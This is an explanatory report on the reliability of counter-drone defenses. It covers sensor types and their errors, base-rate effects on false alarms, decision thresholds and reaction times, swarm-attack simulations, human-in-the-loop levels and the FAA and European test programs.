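# Reliability and escalation risks of autonomous counter-drone defenses

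## How counter-drone defenses work and how much they decide

Counter-drone defense means the equipment and people that detect, identify and stop drones over places such as airports, prisons, stadiums and military bases. Official papers call it counter-UAS or C-UAS, where UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system. Engineers designed ordinary air defenses to shoot down large, fast aircraft, and small drones flying low and slowly often escape them, so counter-drone defense became a separate field. In 2015, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States found only a dozen dedicated products on the market. Holland Michel (2019) counted 537 in *Counter-Drone Systems*, and Unmanned Airspace's trade directory (2026) now lists more than 1,000, though that total also includes services.

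Suppose a small consumer quadcopter is flying toward an airport at 15 meters per second, and nobody at the airport knows who is steering it. The defenders follow a sequence of steps called the engagement chain, in which they detect, track and identify the drone, decide what to do about it, stop it, and check the result.

In many installations, radar detects the drone first. Its pulses bounce off the drone, and software registers an echo. A single echo is weak evidence, but as more arrive, the software links them into a track, which is any moving object the sensors follow over time, whether or not it is a drone. A common tool for this is the Kalman filter, which predicts where the object should be next, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and corrects its estimate of position and speed. The system then points a camera at the track, and an operator or an image-recognition program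 tries to identify the object.

Then someone has to decide what to do, and at an airport the decision is often more about the runway than the drone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns that airports and air traffic services may have no option but to stop or restrict runway traffic, because a collision could be disastrous. Its guidance, as presented in International Airport Review, treats closing the whole airport as a last resort. A team with legal authority to act against the drone may also find the pilot and ask them to land it, or bring it down. According to Holland Michel, a federal team at the 2019 Super Bowl was usually able to find the pilot and ask for the drone to land. Afterwards someone has to approach the drone, which might carry explosives or have a damaged battery that can catch fire, and work out where it came from.

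Defenders have very little time to do all of this. In Holland Michel's example of a public gathering, their system can identify a drone 750 meters away. At 15 meters per second, the drone covers that distance in 50 seconds.

### What the sensors measure and what fools them

*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025) collected data on 260 systems and found that radio-frequency receivers were the most common sensor, present in 64 percent of the 144 systems with enough detail to analyze. These receivers pick up the radio link between a drone and its controller and compare features such as frequency, bandwidth and timing with a library of known drone signals, according to the US Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations* guide (2026). With several antennas, they can also locate the person at the controls, which few other sensors can do. In cities, interference from two-way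 radios, power lines and even LED lights causes false alarms. Missed drones are a more serious problem. A drone on a pre-programmed route sends no control signal, one controlled through the mobile phone network is hard to distinguish from ordinary phone traffic, and one controlled through a fiber-optic cable needs no radio link. The Department of Defense guide describes mobile-network and fiber-optic control as increasingly common, so a prepared opponent can avoid radio-frequency receivers more easily than other sensors.

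Radar, used in 55 percent of the systems, can detect a drone that transmits nothing. It sends out radio waves and measures the reflections, which give range, direction and speed toward or away from the antenna, by day or night. It commonly mistakes birds for drones. Dominicus (2021), in *New Generation of Counter UAS Systems*, a paper on the work of the NATO research group that he chaired, explains that small drones and birds return similar echoes and fly at similar speeds along similar paths. More sophisticated radars can separate them by counting propellers and measuring how fast the blades turn. Radar software also relies heavily on movement to pick an aircraft out of the background, and *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025) reports that radar struggles to tell a hovering drone from a static object.

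Visible-light cameras appear in 47 percent of the systems, and thermal cameras, which record the heat of motors and batteries, in 35 percent. Their great advantage is that a person can look at the picture. But a distant bird or airplane can look like a drone, a low sun behind the target washes it out, and fog obscures the view of both kinds of camera. Thermal images are also coarser and lose contrast on hot days. A camera zoomed in far enough to recognize a drone covers only a narrow patch of sky, so the operator generally needs another sensor to know where to point it.

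Acoustic sensors are rare, at 10 percent. Microphones record the whine of the propellers, and software matches it against known drones. Birds do not whine, so microphones are good at telling drones from birds, which is the hardest distinction for radar. But their range is a few hundred meters at best, and wind, traffic or machinery can drown out the sound. Lidar (4 percent), which measures distance with laser pulses, and simple infrared detectors (2 percent) make up the remainder.

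Defenses combine sensors because different sensors make different mistakes. A gull can look like a drone on radar, but it emits no radio signal and makes no propeller noise. A drone on a pre-programmed route emits no radio signal but still returns a radar echo. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) pairs radar with microphones for this reason and finds that the combination performs better. Designers can merge the raw data, which keeps the most information, merge features extracted from it, or process each sensor's data separately and then combine the results. Combining sensors does not help when they fail from the same cause, such as a building that blocks both radar and cameras.

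Specialists widely agree that no single sensor is enough, yet 53 percent of the 144 systems use only one detection method. Another 9 percent use two, 15 percent use three and 23 percent use four or more. In 2019 Holland Michel found that 190 of the 323 products that could detect drones, or 59 percent, used a single sensor. The two samples differ, so the small drop may not reflect a real change. Both also count products on offer, not installed systems. The 2025 researchers found that only 5 percent of the more than 200 European drone incidents they reviewed involved a working detection system.

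The other reason to merge sensors automatically is to save labor. In the older systems that Dominicus describes, one person watches the radar and hands each contact to a second person on the camera. These two or a superior decide what to do, and often another person operates the jammer. A host government can staff that for a summit lasting a few days, but Dominicus considers it impossible for protecting an air base year-round.

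### Four outcomes and three questions

A drone detector can raise a false alarm, by reporting a bird or balloon as a drone, or it can miss a real drone. Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. Dominicus recommends setting the radar to be very sensitive and using a camera or lidar to filter out the many false alarms that result.

A detection system can miss fewer drones by raising more false alarms, so one error rate alone is not enough to judge it. Army Recognition reports a false negative rate below 2 percent for Bullfrog, a robotic machine-gun mount from the American firm Allen Control Systems, meaning that it misses fewer than one drone in fifty. That may be very good, but the figure is much more useful alongside a false-alarm rate, because a system that raised an alarm at every bird would miss no drones.

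Whether an alarm is correct also depends on whether it is meant to indicate any drone or only a hostile one. People in the field often conflate whether an object is a drone, whose it is, and whether its operator intends harm.

The term "identification" can be misleading. In Dominicus's usage, classifying a drone means telling a quadcopter from a fixed-wing aircraft, and identifying it means naming the exact model, such as a DJI Mavic Air 2. The model name confirms that the object is a drone but is little evidence of who owns it, since the Chinese manufacturer DJI held over 77 percent of the American consumer market in March 2020, and hobbyists, police forces and smugglers can all buy the same aircraft.

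Determining who owns a drone requires other evidence, such as a list of authorized flights, a registration number that the drone broadcasts, or, on a battlefield, an electronic friend-or-foe signal. During the 2019 Super Bowl, Holland Michel reports, an FBI team came within seconds of acting against a drone that sensors had correctly detected but that belonged to an authorized camera crew. Armies have the same difficulty because many friendly drones carry no friend-or-foe equipment and are similar or identical to enemy ones, according to the U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for its combat units.

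Defenders can know for certain who owns a drone and still not know the operator's intent, because an attacker can steal a registered drone. A camera may show a grenade under the fuselage, and a fast, straight approach to a crowd suggests an attack, but defenders often have to guess. Their guess should depend on who usually flies drones in the area. In the European incidents that the 2025 researchers reviewed, 55 percent of the operators were "uninhibited", meaning people who often break the rules without necessarily intending harm. Another 25 percent were criminals, including smugglers, and 10 percent were terrorists, so a team that treated every intruder in that sample as a terrorist would have been wrong nine times out of ten. These shares rest on analysts' judgments about motive and would be very different in a war zone.

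Sometimes defenders cannot determine in time what is flying, who is flying it or why. Over 17 days in December 2023, unidentified drones appeared on and off above Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026), which summarizes a new Pentagon handbook, reports that the Air Force had to move its F-22 fighters elsewhere before officials could answer any of those questions.

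### Ways to stop a drone

Most products that stop drones attack the radio signals drones rely on. Of the 362 that Holland Michel found in 2019, 259 used jamming, which drowns a signal in radio noise. If defenders jam the control link, the drone usually lands or flies back to its starting point, depending on its settings. An attacker can set the target as the drone's "home", so that jamming sends the drone there. Jamming satellite navigation instead may make the drone hover, land or head home, but this jamming also affects every other receiver nearby.

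In spoofing, the defenders transmit false navigation signals, so the drone's receiver computes a wrong position and the drone steers itself off course or into the ground. In a radio takeover, they break into the control link and fly the drone themselves. Dominicus and Holland Michel both classify takeover as spoofing, but it attacks the link to the pilot rather than the satellite signal, and a well-protected link can resist it. Jamming or taking over a control link has no effect on a drone that flies without one.

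Lasers and microwaves act directly on the drone. In good weather, a laser can burn through part of the airframe or the electronics from several kilometers away. At low power, it can blind the camera. A high-power microwave weapon's pulse disables electronics. Its beam spreads, which limits its range but lets it hit several drones at once. Both weapons cost little per shot, although the laser itself can be expensive.

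Physical defenses shoot, ram or catch the drone. A soldier with a rifle will very rarely hit a small drone. Radar-aimed guns do better, especially with shells that burst into pellets near the target. Missiles can work, but they cost too much to make sense against a cheap target. In 2017, a Patriot, an American missile built to destroy aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down a quadcopter. An interceptor drone rams its target or blows up beside it, and because it flies close, it can also give its operators a better look before they commit. Nets fired from a gun or another drone may capture the target intact for investigators. Any method that stops a drone in flight may also drop it on people below.

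### Who makes the decision

Discussions of automated weapons classify them by the human operator's role. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines the three usual terms as they relate to Pentagon policy. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the system selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and engages targets without further intervention once activated. If the operator freezes, a weapon with a human on the loop still fires, but one with a human in the loop does not.

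These terms describe how people use a system at a particular step, and that can differ between steps. Bullfrog finds, identifies, tracks and aims at a drone without help. In the version that the US Marine Corps selected, it then waits for an operator to approve the shot, according to TechSpot. Janes, a defense publisher, calls the same product fully autonomous with a human on the loop. Army Recognition mentions both semi-autonomous and fully autonomous modes, so the two descriptions probably refer to different settings of the same gun. Air defenses have had such settings for decades. Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop, while CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute, describes its automatic mode as so different that it marked a break in the evolution of air defense.

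Orders can also change who or what may decide to act against a drone, even when the equipment stays the same. In 2021 Col. Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that the Pentagon did not have the authority to take the human out of the loop, according to ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021). That limit applied whatever the equipment could do. Since December 2025 a new memorandum has given commanders of bases in the United States more discretion to act against drones, according to the *Fact Sheet* from the Department of War (also called the Department of Defense).

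The Army's 2023 manual, since replaced by a May 2025 edition according to a Soldier Systems notice, sets three levels of permission to fire, all subject to the rules of engagement. Under "weapons free", soldiers may engage any drone that they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may engage only drones that they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defense or on orders from above. If a track is certainly a drone but nobody can attribute it to either side, soldiers may engage it under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight", even though the sensor data are the same.

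The Pentagon handbook says that artificial intelligence "does not counter drones. People do." It assigns software to sort and flag sensor data and leaves engagement to people, which is a fair account of who fires. TechSpot objects that with Bullfrog, human oversight shrinks to one decision, perhaps made under pressure and based largely on what the software reports. The operator can approve or refuse only the tracks that the software presents, so if it wrongly dismisses a drone as a bird, no person reviews that decision, even in a system with a human in the loop.

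Dominicus's group went further, recommending that the next generation of systems move from humans in the loop toward humans on the loop, with fully autonomous action possible when the method of stopping the drone carries little risk or when the threat is high. If the worst result of an error is a hobbyist's drone caught in a net, automation can do little harm. A high threat makes delay more dangerous, but it does not make a mistaken shot less harmful.

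## What calculation shows about false alarms, reaction time and mass attacks

Suppose, for illustration, that an airport's sensors follow 10,000 harmless tracks a day, mostly birds and ordinary aircraft, plus two unauthorized drones. The detection software raises an alarm for 95 percent of the drones and 0.5 percent of the harmless tracks. On an average day it produces 1.9 true alarms (0.95 × 2) and 50 false ones (0.005 × 10,000). Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is therefore under 4 percent, even though it is wrong about only one harmless track in 200.

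At a front line where 200 attacking drones arrive among 1,000 other tracks, the same detector would raise 190 true alarms and 5 false ones. About 97 percent of its alarms would be true because the base rate, here the share of tracks that are intruding or attacking drones, has risen from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 6.

Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

odds that an alarm is true = (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate) × (drones ÷ harmless tracks)

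For this detector the first factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.005, or 190. Multiplying by 2/10,000 gives odds of about 1 to 26 at the airport, and multiplying by 200/1,000 gives 38 to 1 at the front. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same formula to the surveillance of people, where analysts often cite a tiny false-positive rate and wrongly infer that most of the people flagged are real targets. Stefan Axelsson made the same argument in 2000 about software that detects computer intrusions. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), researchers in that field still don't clearly understand what a low false-alarm rate means in practice.

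At the airport, a precision of 90 percent means nine true alarms for each false one, so with 1.9 true alarms a day there can be at most 0.21 false ones. Over 10,000 harmless tracks, that is a false-alarm rate of about 2 in 100,000, some 240 times lower than 0.5 percent. Better detection would hardly improve precision, because even if the software caught every drone, only 2 of 52 alarms would be true at the 0.5 percent rate.

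Adding a second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms if the two sensors make independent errors. Suppose a camera has the same error rates as the radar, and the system raises an alarm only when both detect a drone. With independent errors, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.005 × 0.005, or 2.5 in 100,000. The pair catches only 90 percent of the drones, but precision rises to 88 percent. If the camera also misclassifies one in ten of the harmless tracks that the radar misclassifies, because a distant gull resembles a drone on both sensors, the airport gets five false alarms a day against 1.8 true ones, and precision drops to 27 percent. A manufacturer that multiplies its sensors' error rates together is assuming independence, and that assumption needs testing on real birds.

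Real base rates can be even lower than the imaginary airport's. The US government estimates that there were 350 drone incursions over military installations in 2024, according to Air Force Times' *These wargames explored drone attacks on US military bases*. The Congressional Budget Office's 2026 analysis, *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, cites a federal database of 824 installations. On average, that is less than one incursion per installation every two years. If a detector at an average installation gave just one false alarm a month, about 97 percent of its alarms would be false. The average is only a rough guide, since incursions cluster at certain bases and the count leaves out drones that nobody noticed.

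Drones were far more common at the 2026 World Cup, where the FBI detected almost 1,600 around the 11 American stadiums and seized more than 700, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Victory: How Congress Helped Secure the World Cup* (2026). Detections averaged about four per stadium per day over the 39-day tournament. But very few of the drones seized by early July belonged to malicious operators, according to *Playbook or Rental?*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Even a perfect drone detector would therefore have flagged mostly hobbyists' drones.

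### How sure defenders should be before they fire

The probability that a drone is hostile matters only in relation to what a mistake would cost. Call that probability p. Let H be the harm of shooting at a harmless or friendly drone, C the side effects of any shot, such as falling debris or interference, and L the loss that stopping a hostile drone averts. Firing costs C in every case, plus H if the drone turns out to be harmless, so its expected cost is C + (1 − p)H. Holding fire costs L if the drone is hostile, so its expected cost is pL. Firing is the better choice when C + (1 − p)H is less than pL, which happens when p is above the threshold

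p* = (H + C) / (H + L)

On a front line, a wrong shot may destroy one of the defenders' own cheap drones and drop debris on a field. With illustrative values of H = 5, C = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 6/105, or about 6 percent. At an airport, a shot or a jammer can endanger passengers. With H = 30, C = 50 and L unchanged, the threshold is 80/130, or about 62 percent. The front-line alarm is true 97 percent of the time, which easily justifies a shot and would still do so if H and C were ten times larger. The airport alarm is true less than 4 percent of the time, far below its threshold. The Army's "weapons free" and "weapons tight" orders work roughly like a low and a high threshold.

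Closing the runway raises the threshold for firing, because a hostile drone can then do less damage. If L falls from 100 to 60, the threshold rises to 89 percent. If L falls below C, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, so the shot is not worth taking even against a drone that is certainly hostile.

Defenders can also lower the threshold by choosing a gentler way to stop the drone. CSIS points out that over a packed stadium any projectile, interceptor or falling drone could hit the crowd, and that jamming would disrupt a radio spectrum already full of friendly signals. The World Cup defenses therefore relied on nets that tow the drone away and on a system that takes over its control link and lands it. If a capture has H = 1 and C = 1, the threshold is about 2 percent, so capturing hundreds of drones can be sensible even if very few are dangerous.

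The formula leaves out the chance that the shot fails. If a shot stops a hostile drone with probability k, the denominator becomes H + kL. With k = 0.5, the front-line threshold rises only to 11 percent, while the airport's reaches 100 percent. Using the formula also requires measuring deaths, closed runways and lost drones on a single scale, which may be the hardest part. The formula also assumes that the defenders must decide immediately, although they could often wait for a better look if the drone is still far enough away.

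### How much time the defenders have

Suppose defenders detect a drone 3 kilometers away and must stop it before it comes within 500 meters. The drone has 2,500 meters to fly, which takes a quadcopter 167 seconds at 15 meters per second. A propeller-driven one-way attack drone, which carries a warhead and explodes on its target, takes 50 seconds at 50 meters per second, and a jet-powered one takes 18 seconds at 140 meters per second. If confirming what the track is takes 10 seconds and the defeat method takes another 10 to work, the defenders have 147 seconds to decide about the quadcopter and 30 seconds to decide about the propeller-driven attack drone. They would be two seconds too late to stop the jet-powered drone even if they decided instantly.

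CBO gives detection ranges of about 6 miles for radar and 2.5 miles for radio-frequency receivers. Putting these into the same calculation gives much more time:

| Drone speed | Detection at 3 km (illustrative) | Radio receiver, 2.5 miles (CBO) | Radar, 6 miles (CBO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 147 s | 215 s | 590 s |
| 50 m/s | 30 s | 50 s | 163 s |
| 140 m/s | none | 5 s | 45 s |

The radar column overstates the time available for most decisions. Radar can track a drone at 6 miles, but CBO estimates that visible-light cameras detect small drones only up to about 2 miles away in good light. The 3-kilometer column is therefore closer to the time defenders have if they want a picture before they act. In Holland Michel's example of a public gathering, defenders identify the drone at 750 meters, and a quadcopter would reach the 500-meter line 17 seconds later. CSIS reports that officials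 running the World Cup's air defense put their decision window at roughly 90 seconds from detection.

The range of the defeat method also matters. According to CBO, fixed jammers reach 1 to 2 miles and handheld ones about 550 yards (503 meters). A guard with a handheld jammer standing next to the protected building cannot start jamming until the drone has almost reached the line where it should already have stopped.

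Ten seconds is also only a rough middle value for how long the defeat method takes. A jammer that broadcasts in all directions can cut a control link almost at once, though the drone may take longer to give up its mission. According to CBO, lasers and microwaves must keep their beam on the target for a dwell time of tens of seconds. A 30-second dwell against the 50-meter-per-second drone would leave 10 seconds for a decision instead of 30. In *A Multi-physics Simulation Framework for High-power Microwave Counter-unmanned Aerial System Design* (2026), a continuous microwave beam needs about 1.5 seconds at 20 meters and 6 seconds at 40, because the required time grows with the square of the distance.

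*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a drone approaching a stretch of coast at 6 meters per second. The defense software required radar and a radio receiver to agree, then a camera to confirm, and then a supervisor to approve an interception. With the supervisor's delay set to zero, the sequence took 12.2 seconds on average. Nearly all of that was time the drone spent flying from the range of one sensor into the range of the next, and software processing time was negligible. The clock started when microphones first picked up the drone. With the microphones switched off, the measured time fell to 5.4 seconds, although the defense reacted no faster. Reaction times from different systems are therefore hard to compare, since each may start the clock at a different event.

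Borghoff and colleagues then varied how long the supervisor took to approve an interception. Approval after 0, 5 or 10 seconds led to an interception mission in all 20 runs at each setting, but approval after 20 seconds led to none. Although the drone had not reached its target by then, the software had discarded the evidence, because the camera could confirm the intruder for only about 8.5 seconds and each confirmation expired after 10. The researchers had chosen the 10-second limit, and they recommend setting it with the expected human decision time in mind. A longer limit would help a slow supervisor but would also let the system act on older information.

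Defenders may also want to check whether a drone has permission to be there. Shoufan and Alkadi (2021), in *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making*, proposed connecting counter-drone systems to two official databases, one of registered drones and one of authorized flights, and designed eight protocols for doubtful cases. If a drone broadcasts no identification, the system looks for anyone with permission to fly there at that time. If it finds a match, it notifies the aviation authority, which contacts the operator. Depending on the answer, the authority tells the defenders to tolerate the drone, stop it immediately, or stop it after giving the operator time to land.

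In the simulation, this clarification took about 2.5 seconds for a single drone. With 50 drones at once, one of the protocols averaged 3.3 seconds per drone, and with 250 the slowest missing-identification case took 7.5 seconds. In 2.5 seconds, a quadcopter flies about 38 meters and a drone moving at 50 meters per second flies 125 meters. A later journal article, *Contingency Clarification Protocols for Reliable Counter-Drone Operation* (2023), also reports a delay of only a few seconds, notable only when defenders must act immediately.

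That seems a short delay to accept to avoid shooting down an authorized camera drone, but the figures don't include the human operator's response time, as Shoufan and Alkadi acknowledge. They also ran everything on one computer, without real network delays. An operator who needs 20 seconds to notice and answer a message would use up most of the 30 seconds in the earlier example. An attacker could also fly without identification while someone else has permission nearby, so that the defenders spend their time questioning the wrong person.

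### When many drones come at once

If twenty of the 50-meter-per-second drones arrive together, the operator has 30 seconds to respond. If each approval takes 15 seconds, they can approve shots at only two drones. Approving all twenty individually would take one operator 300 seconds, so finishing in time would require ten operators who divide the targets perfectly.

Group approval keeps a human in the loop but removes this bottleneck, since one 15-second decision can cover all twenty drones. The weapons then become the limit. The defense has 25 seconds left, including the 10 already set aside for the defeat method, so a weapon that needs 10 seconds per drone can stop two. Stopping all twenty would take ten such weapons.

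Group approval also changes how mistakes are distributed. If each track in the group has a 97 percent chance of being hostile, as in the front-line example, and errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are hostile is only about 59 percent. On average, the operator authorizes one wrong target for every two groups. If errors share a cause, such as software misreading a returning formation of friendly drones, the average stays the same, but the mistakes are concentrated in a few groups made up entirely of friendly drones.

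Supervising a group can also overload a person. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies from a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person could supervise 100 robots but the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. The robots were on the supervisor's own side, so the finding is only loosely relevant to approving shots at unknown aircraft.

The time between drones matters as much as the number of drones. A crew that needs 15 seconds per drone can keep up if one arrives every 20 seconds. If one arrives every 10 seconds, the backlog grows by a drone every half minute until some get through. *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (2022) found a similar tipping point for ships defending against missiles. The chance of a missile getting through fell as the ships' interception rate, range and number of interceptor units increased,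 and it fell steeply past a critical point.

In *UAV Swarm Attack*, a US Naval Postgraduate School study, Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues (2012) simulated eight explosive drones attacking a destroyer at 69 meters per second. The ship had machine guns and two Phalanx mounts, which are radar-guided rapid-fire guns. Over 500 runs, an average of 3.82 drones hit the ship. With ten attackers the average was 5.4, and this increase of about 1.6 hits from two extra drones suggests that the guns were already saturated. Better weapons helped more than better sensors, and additional Phalanx mounts cut the average for eight attackers to 2.50 hits.

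These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The simulated sensors had a 40 percent chance of detecting each drone at 1,000 meters, 50 percent at 500 and 60 percent at 250. The team partly assumed these values to keep the study unclassified. If the chances are independent, a drone escapes detection at all three distances only 12 percent of the time, so about 1.2 of ten attackers arrive undetected. That largely explains why even unrealistically good guns still let through 1.3 hits on average in the ten-drone case. But a drone that is hard to detect at 1,000 meters, because it is small or flies low, is probably hard to detect at 500 too. If the misses overlapped completely, four of the ten would arrive undetected and, at the study's 90 percent hit rate, score 3.6 hits. Better sensors would then matter much more than the study concluded.

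The model also used a fixed drone speed and had no human approval step. At 69 meters per second, a drone covers the last 1,000 meters in about 14 seconds, so a single 15-second approval would have kept the guns from firing.

Newer simulations focus on which drone to shoot first. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, simulated 50 drones attacking three zones of different value, defended by four weapons. A hand-written rule based on each drone's explosive power and distance from valuable zones let through 52 percent of the maximum possible damage. A program that learned its own strategy by trial and error still let through 41 percent. Palmas intends the program to advise a human operator, but the simulation allows no time for one. The fastest drones fly at 30 meters per second and start about 125 meters from the center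 of the nearest zone, so on a straight path they arrive in little more than four seconds. Every object in the simulation is a hostile drone, so the program never encounters a bird, a decoy or a friendly aircraft.

In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026), defending drones intercepted 99.9 percent of attackers over 5,000 simulated runs, but under assumptions that favored the defense. Those runs left out sensing uncertainty, and the simulation counted an attacker as intercepted once it came within a set distance of a defender, which is easier than hitting it.

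Simplified mathematical models can also give wrong results. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) tested three such models of 200 defenders facing about 2,000 attackers. Two agreed well with repeated random simulation, but the third greatly overestimated the defended unit's chance of survival.

Most of these attackers also fly their planned routes whatever the defenders do. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) gave its attackers evasive maneuvers. When each defender simply chased the nearest attacker, 17 percent of the attackers reached the target in the median run and 80 percent in the worst. Tactics that spread the defenders out, or that used game theory to anticipate the attackers' moves, reduced this to zero in the median run and 25 percent in the worst. The researchers call their interception model highly simplified and consider it unrealistic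 at closing speeds of hundreds of meters per second, where a human operator would also have the least time.

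## Controlled tests of drone detection and interception

The calculations above assume detection and false-alarm rates. To measure the actual rates, testers must know what is in the air at every moment, so they usually fly the drones themselves and record each one's path. They can then count how many flights the equipment detected and how many alarms it raised when none of their drones was nearby.

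### Airport tests in the United States

In 2018 Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, to run tests of this kind at five airports. The agency began in February 2022 and planned to finish by the end of September 2023, according to the FAA's *Airport Safety and Airspace Hazard Mitigation and Enforcement (Section 383)*. Two of its officials, Lyons and Patterson (2024), in *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process*, count 14,772 flights by a fleet of 42 drones at Atlantic City, Syracuse, Huntsville, Seattle and Rickenbacker in Ohio. Eighteen companies supplied 30 products, including radio receivers, radars, cameras and devices that interrupt or take over a drone's control link. Many of the products did not make it to the end:

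| | Detecting drones | Stopping drones |
|---|---|---|
| Products tested | 21 | 9 |
| Share of products that completed the program | 62% | 33% |
| Companies that passed | 9 | 3 |
| Companies that washed out | 2 | 4 |

The percentages cover 13 detection products and 3 products for stopping drones. The table excludes another seven companies that backed out before signing a contract, for reasons such as the war in Ukraine and supply problems.

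Lyons and Patterson say products failed mainly because of "RF and performance", where RF means radio frequency. They don't say whether the products interfered with the airport's radio signals or the signals interfered with the products. The difference matters to an airport because a product that detects every drone could still be unusable if it interferes with navigation equipment.

The 62 percent figure is the share of products that got through the stages of the program, not a detection rate. Flex Force (2023), which makes the Dronebuster jammer, describes those stages in a press release. The FAA first tested the device at Atlantic City and, after it passed there in early 2023, selected it for tests at the other four airports. A company that passes has an incentive to announce it, while the FAA's presentation does not name the companies that failed.

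The FAA was still analyzing how well the systems had performed when it released the completion figures, according to Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results*. Lyons and Patterson give no detection or false-alarm rates, so almost 15,000 flights have so far given buyers little more than a pass rate. They explain that the agency wanted to write a performance standard for airports, not to choose a best product or approve any vendor.

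From February 2016 to December 2017, the FAA and other agencies assessed or observed detection systems at airports in Atlantic City, New York, Denver and Dallas-Fort Worth, under cooperative agreements with the manufacturers. In a letter to airports, the FAA (2018) concluded that the technology was not ready for use at civilian airports. Radio interference was higher than the testers had expected, and in some cases it made detection impossible. Drones were harder to detect when they hovered or flew autonomously. The systems also needed many people to operate them and identify false positives.

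In December 2018, Insurance Journal carried a Bloomberg report on the letter that described "a large number of false sightings". The letter's complaint about the labor needed to recognize false positives suggests that there were many, but it gives no number, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from it.

The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019) helps explain why drone-detection sensors struggle at airports. Large airliners reflect radio signals, which can make a receiver place a drone in the wrong spot. A camera following radar cues can swing toward a bird, or toward a distant airliner that the system has mistaken for something small and close. These explanations are general industry knowledge that the FAA shared as a courtesy, not measurements.

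Going from "not ready" in 2018 to a 62 percent completion rate may well be progress, but the two rounds have no published measure in common, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

American agencies tested more equipment in 2026. In April the FAA hosted the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) for five days of trials against several kinds of drone, and Jia (2026), in *TSA Counter Drone Testing*, reports that the teams collected performance data. In July the TSA led further tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. FAA staff mainly observed, but they also recorded the radio emissions of each device meant to stop drones, according to Healey (2026), in *TSA cUAS Testing Support*. The FAA's *Risk Appetite and RF Threshold Associated with C-UAS in an Airport Environment* (2026) describes a second week, when FAA researchers studied how the systems would perform at an airport. Neither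 Jia nor Healey gives any scores.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) may be a better source of public numbers. In September 2026, its urban security laboratory took first responders to a federal test site for a week, where they tried drone-stopping devices against several aircraft. The assessment was part of a program that evaluates equipment police and fire departments can buy, and DHS (2026) says the program's reports include final test results.

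An FAA advisory committee recommended more formal testing, with set protocols and approved outside testers, according to ACI-NA, the trade association of North American airports. In November 2026 the Department of Transportation announced a joint process for federal agencies to evaluate and deploy counter-drone technology, as reported in Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

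### A common test method in Europe

Test results are only comparable if the tests measure the same things in the same way. The COURAGEOUS project, funded by the European Union's Internal Security Fund, wrote a common method for testing the detection, tracking and identification of drones. Its partners included the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, the Dutch research organization TNO and Interpol. The method became CWA 18150, a freely available "workshop agreement" that may later develop into a full standard.

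The document starts from ten scenarios: a prison, an airport, a nuclear plant, a government building, a stadium, an outdoor concert, a political rally, an international summit, a land border and a sea border. Each scenario describes the surroundings, the kind of drone and the operator's aim. Experts consulted by the project rated the prison riskiest, because it lies in an urban area that nobody can control completely, and the summit least risky, because the hosts can bring in several defenses and restrict access. Users can add their own scenarios.

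The scoring compares the tracks a system reports with the drone's true path and counts the results in seconds. Suppose a test drone flies for 300 seconds and the system correctly tracks it for 240 of them, but also tracks a gull for 60 seconds and labels it a drone. That gives 240 seconds of true positives, 60 of false negatives (the drone was there but was not tracked) and 60 of false positives. Precision is 240 ÷ (240 + 60), or 80 percent. Recall, the share of the drone's flight that the system tracked, is also 80 percent. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is therefore 80 percent.

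Scoring by time gives the same weight to errors that differ in practice. The 60 missed seconds harm the defenders far more if they come at the start of the flight, where they take away a minute of warning, than if they are scattered through it. Sixty one-second false alarms also count the same as one gull followed for a minute, although an operator would find them much more disruptive. The method includes response time and detection range as further measures, which should catch late detections.

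Each measure then becomes a score from 0 to 1, and users decide how much weight to give each one. A prison that gives more weight to early warning and an airport that gives more weight to false alarms could reasonably rank the same two products in opposite orders.

The project tried out the method in Greece, Belgium and Spain. Testers flew commercial and homebuilt drones with GPS loggers that recorded their true paths, and kept the autopilot records as a check. Most flights followed pre-programmed routes at various heights and speeds. Police units also flew unscripted blind missions to imitate a more erratic pilot. The participating companies had to deliver their data in a common format, and the researchers compared it with the GPS records.

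*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* concludes that its method can tell better systems from worse ones, but readers cannot check this because the performance data are not public. The paper says the data are too sensitive to share because the systems protect critical infrastructure. The project did publish the method and the data format.

Testers have good reason to keep results secret, since a table showing which drones each product misses would help an attacker. But secrecy leaves prisons and small airports dependent on manufacturers' claims. The FAA published overall completion rates without naming anyone. Testers could also publish ranges of detection and false-alarm rates without product names, which would give buyers much more information.

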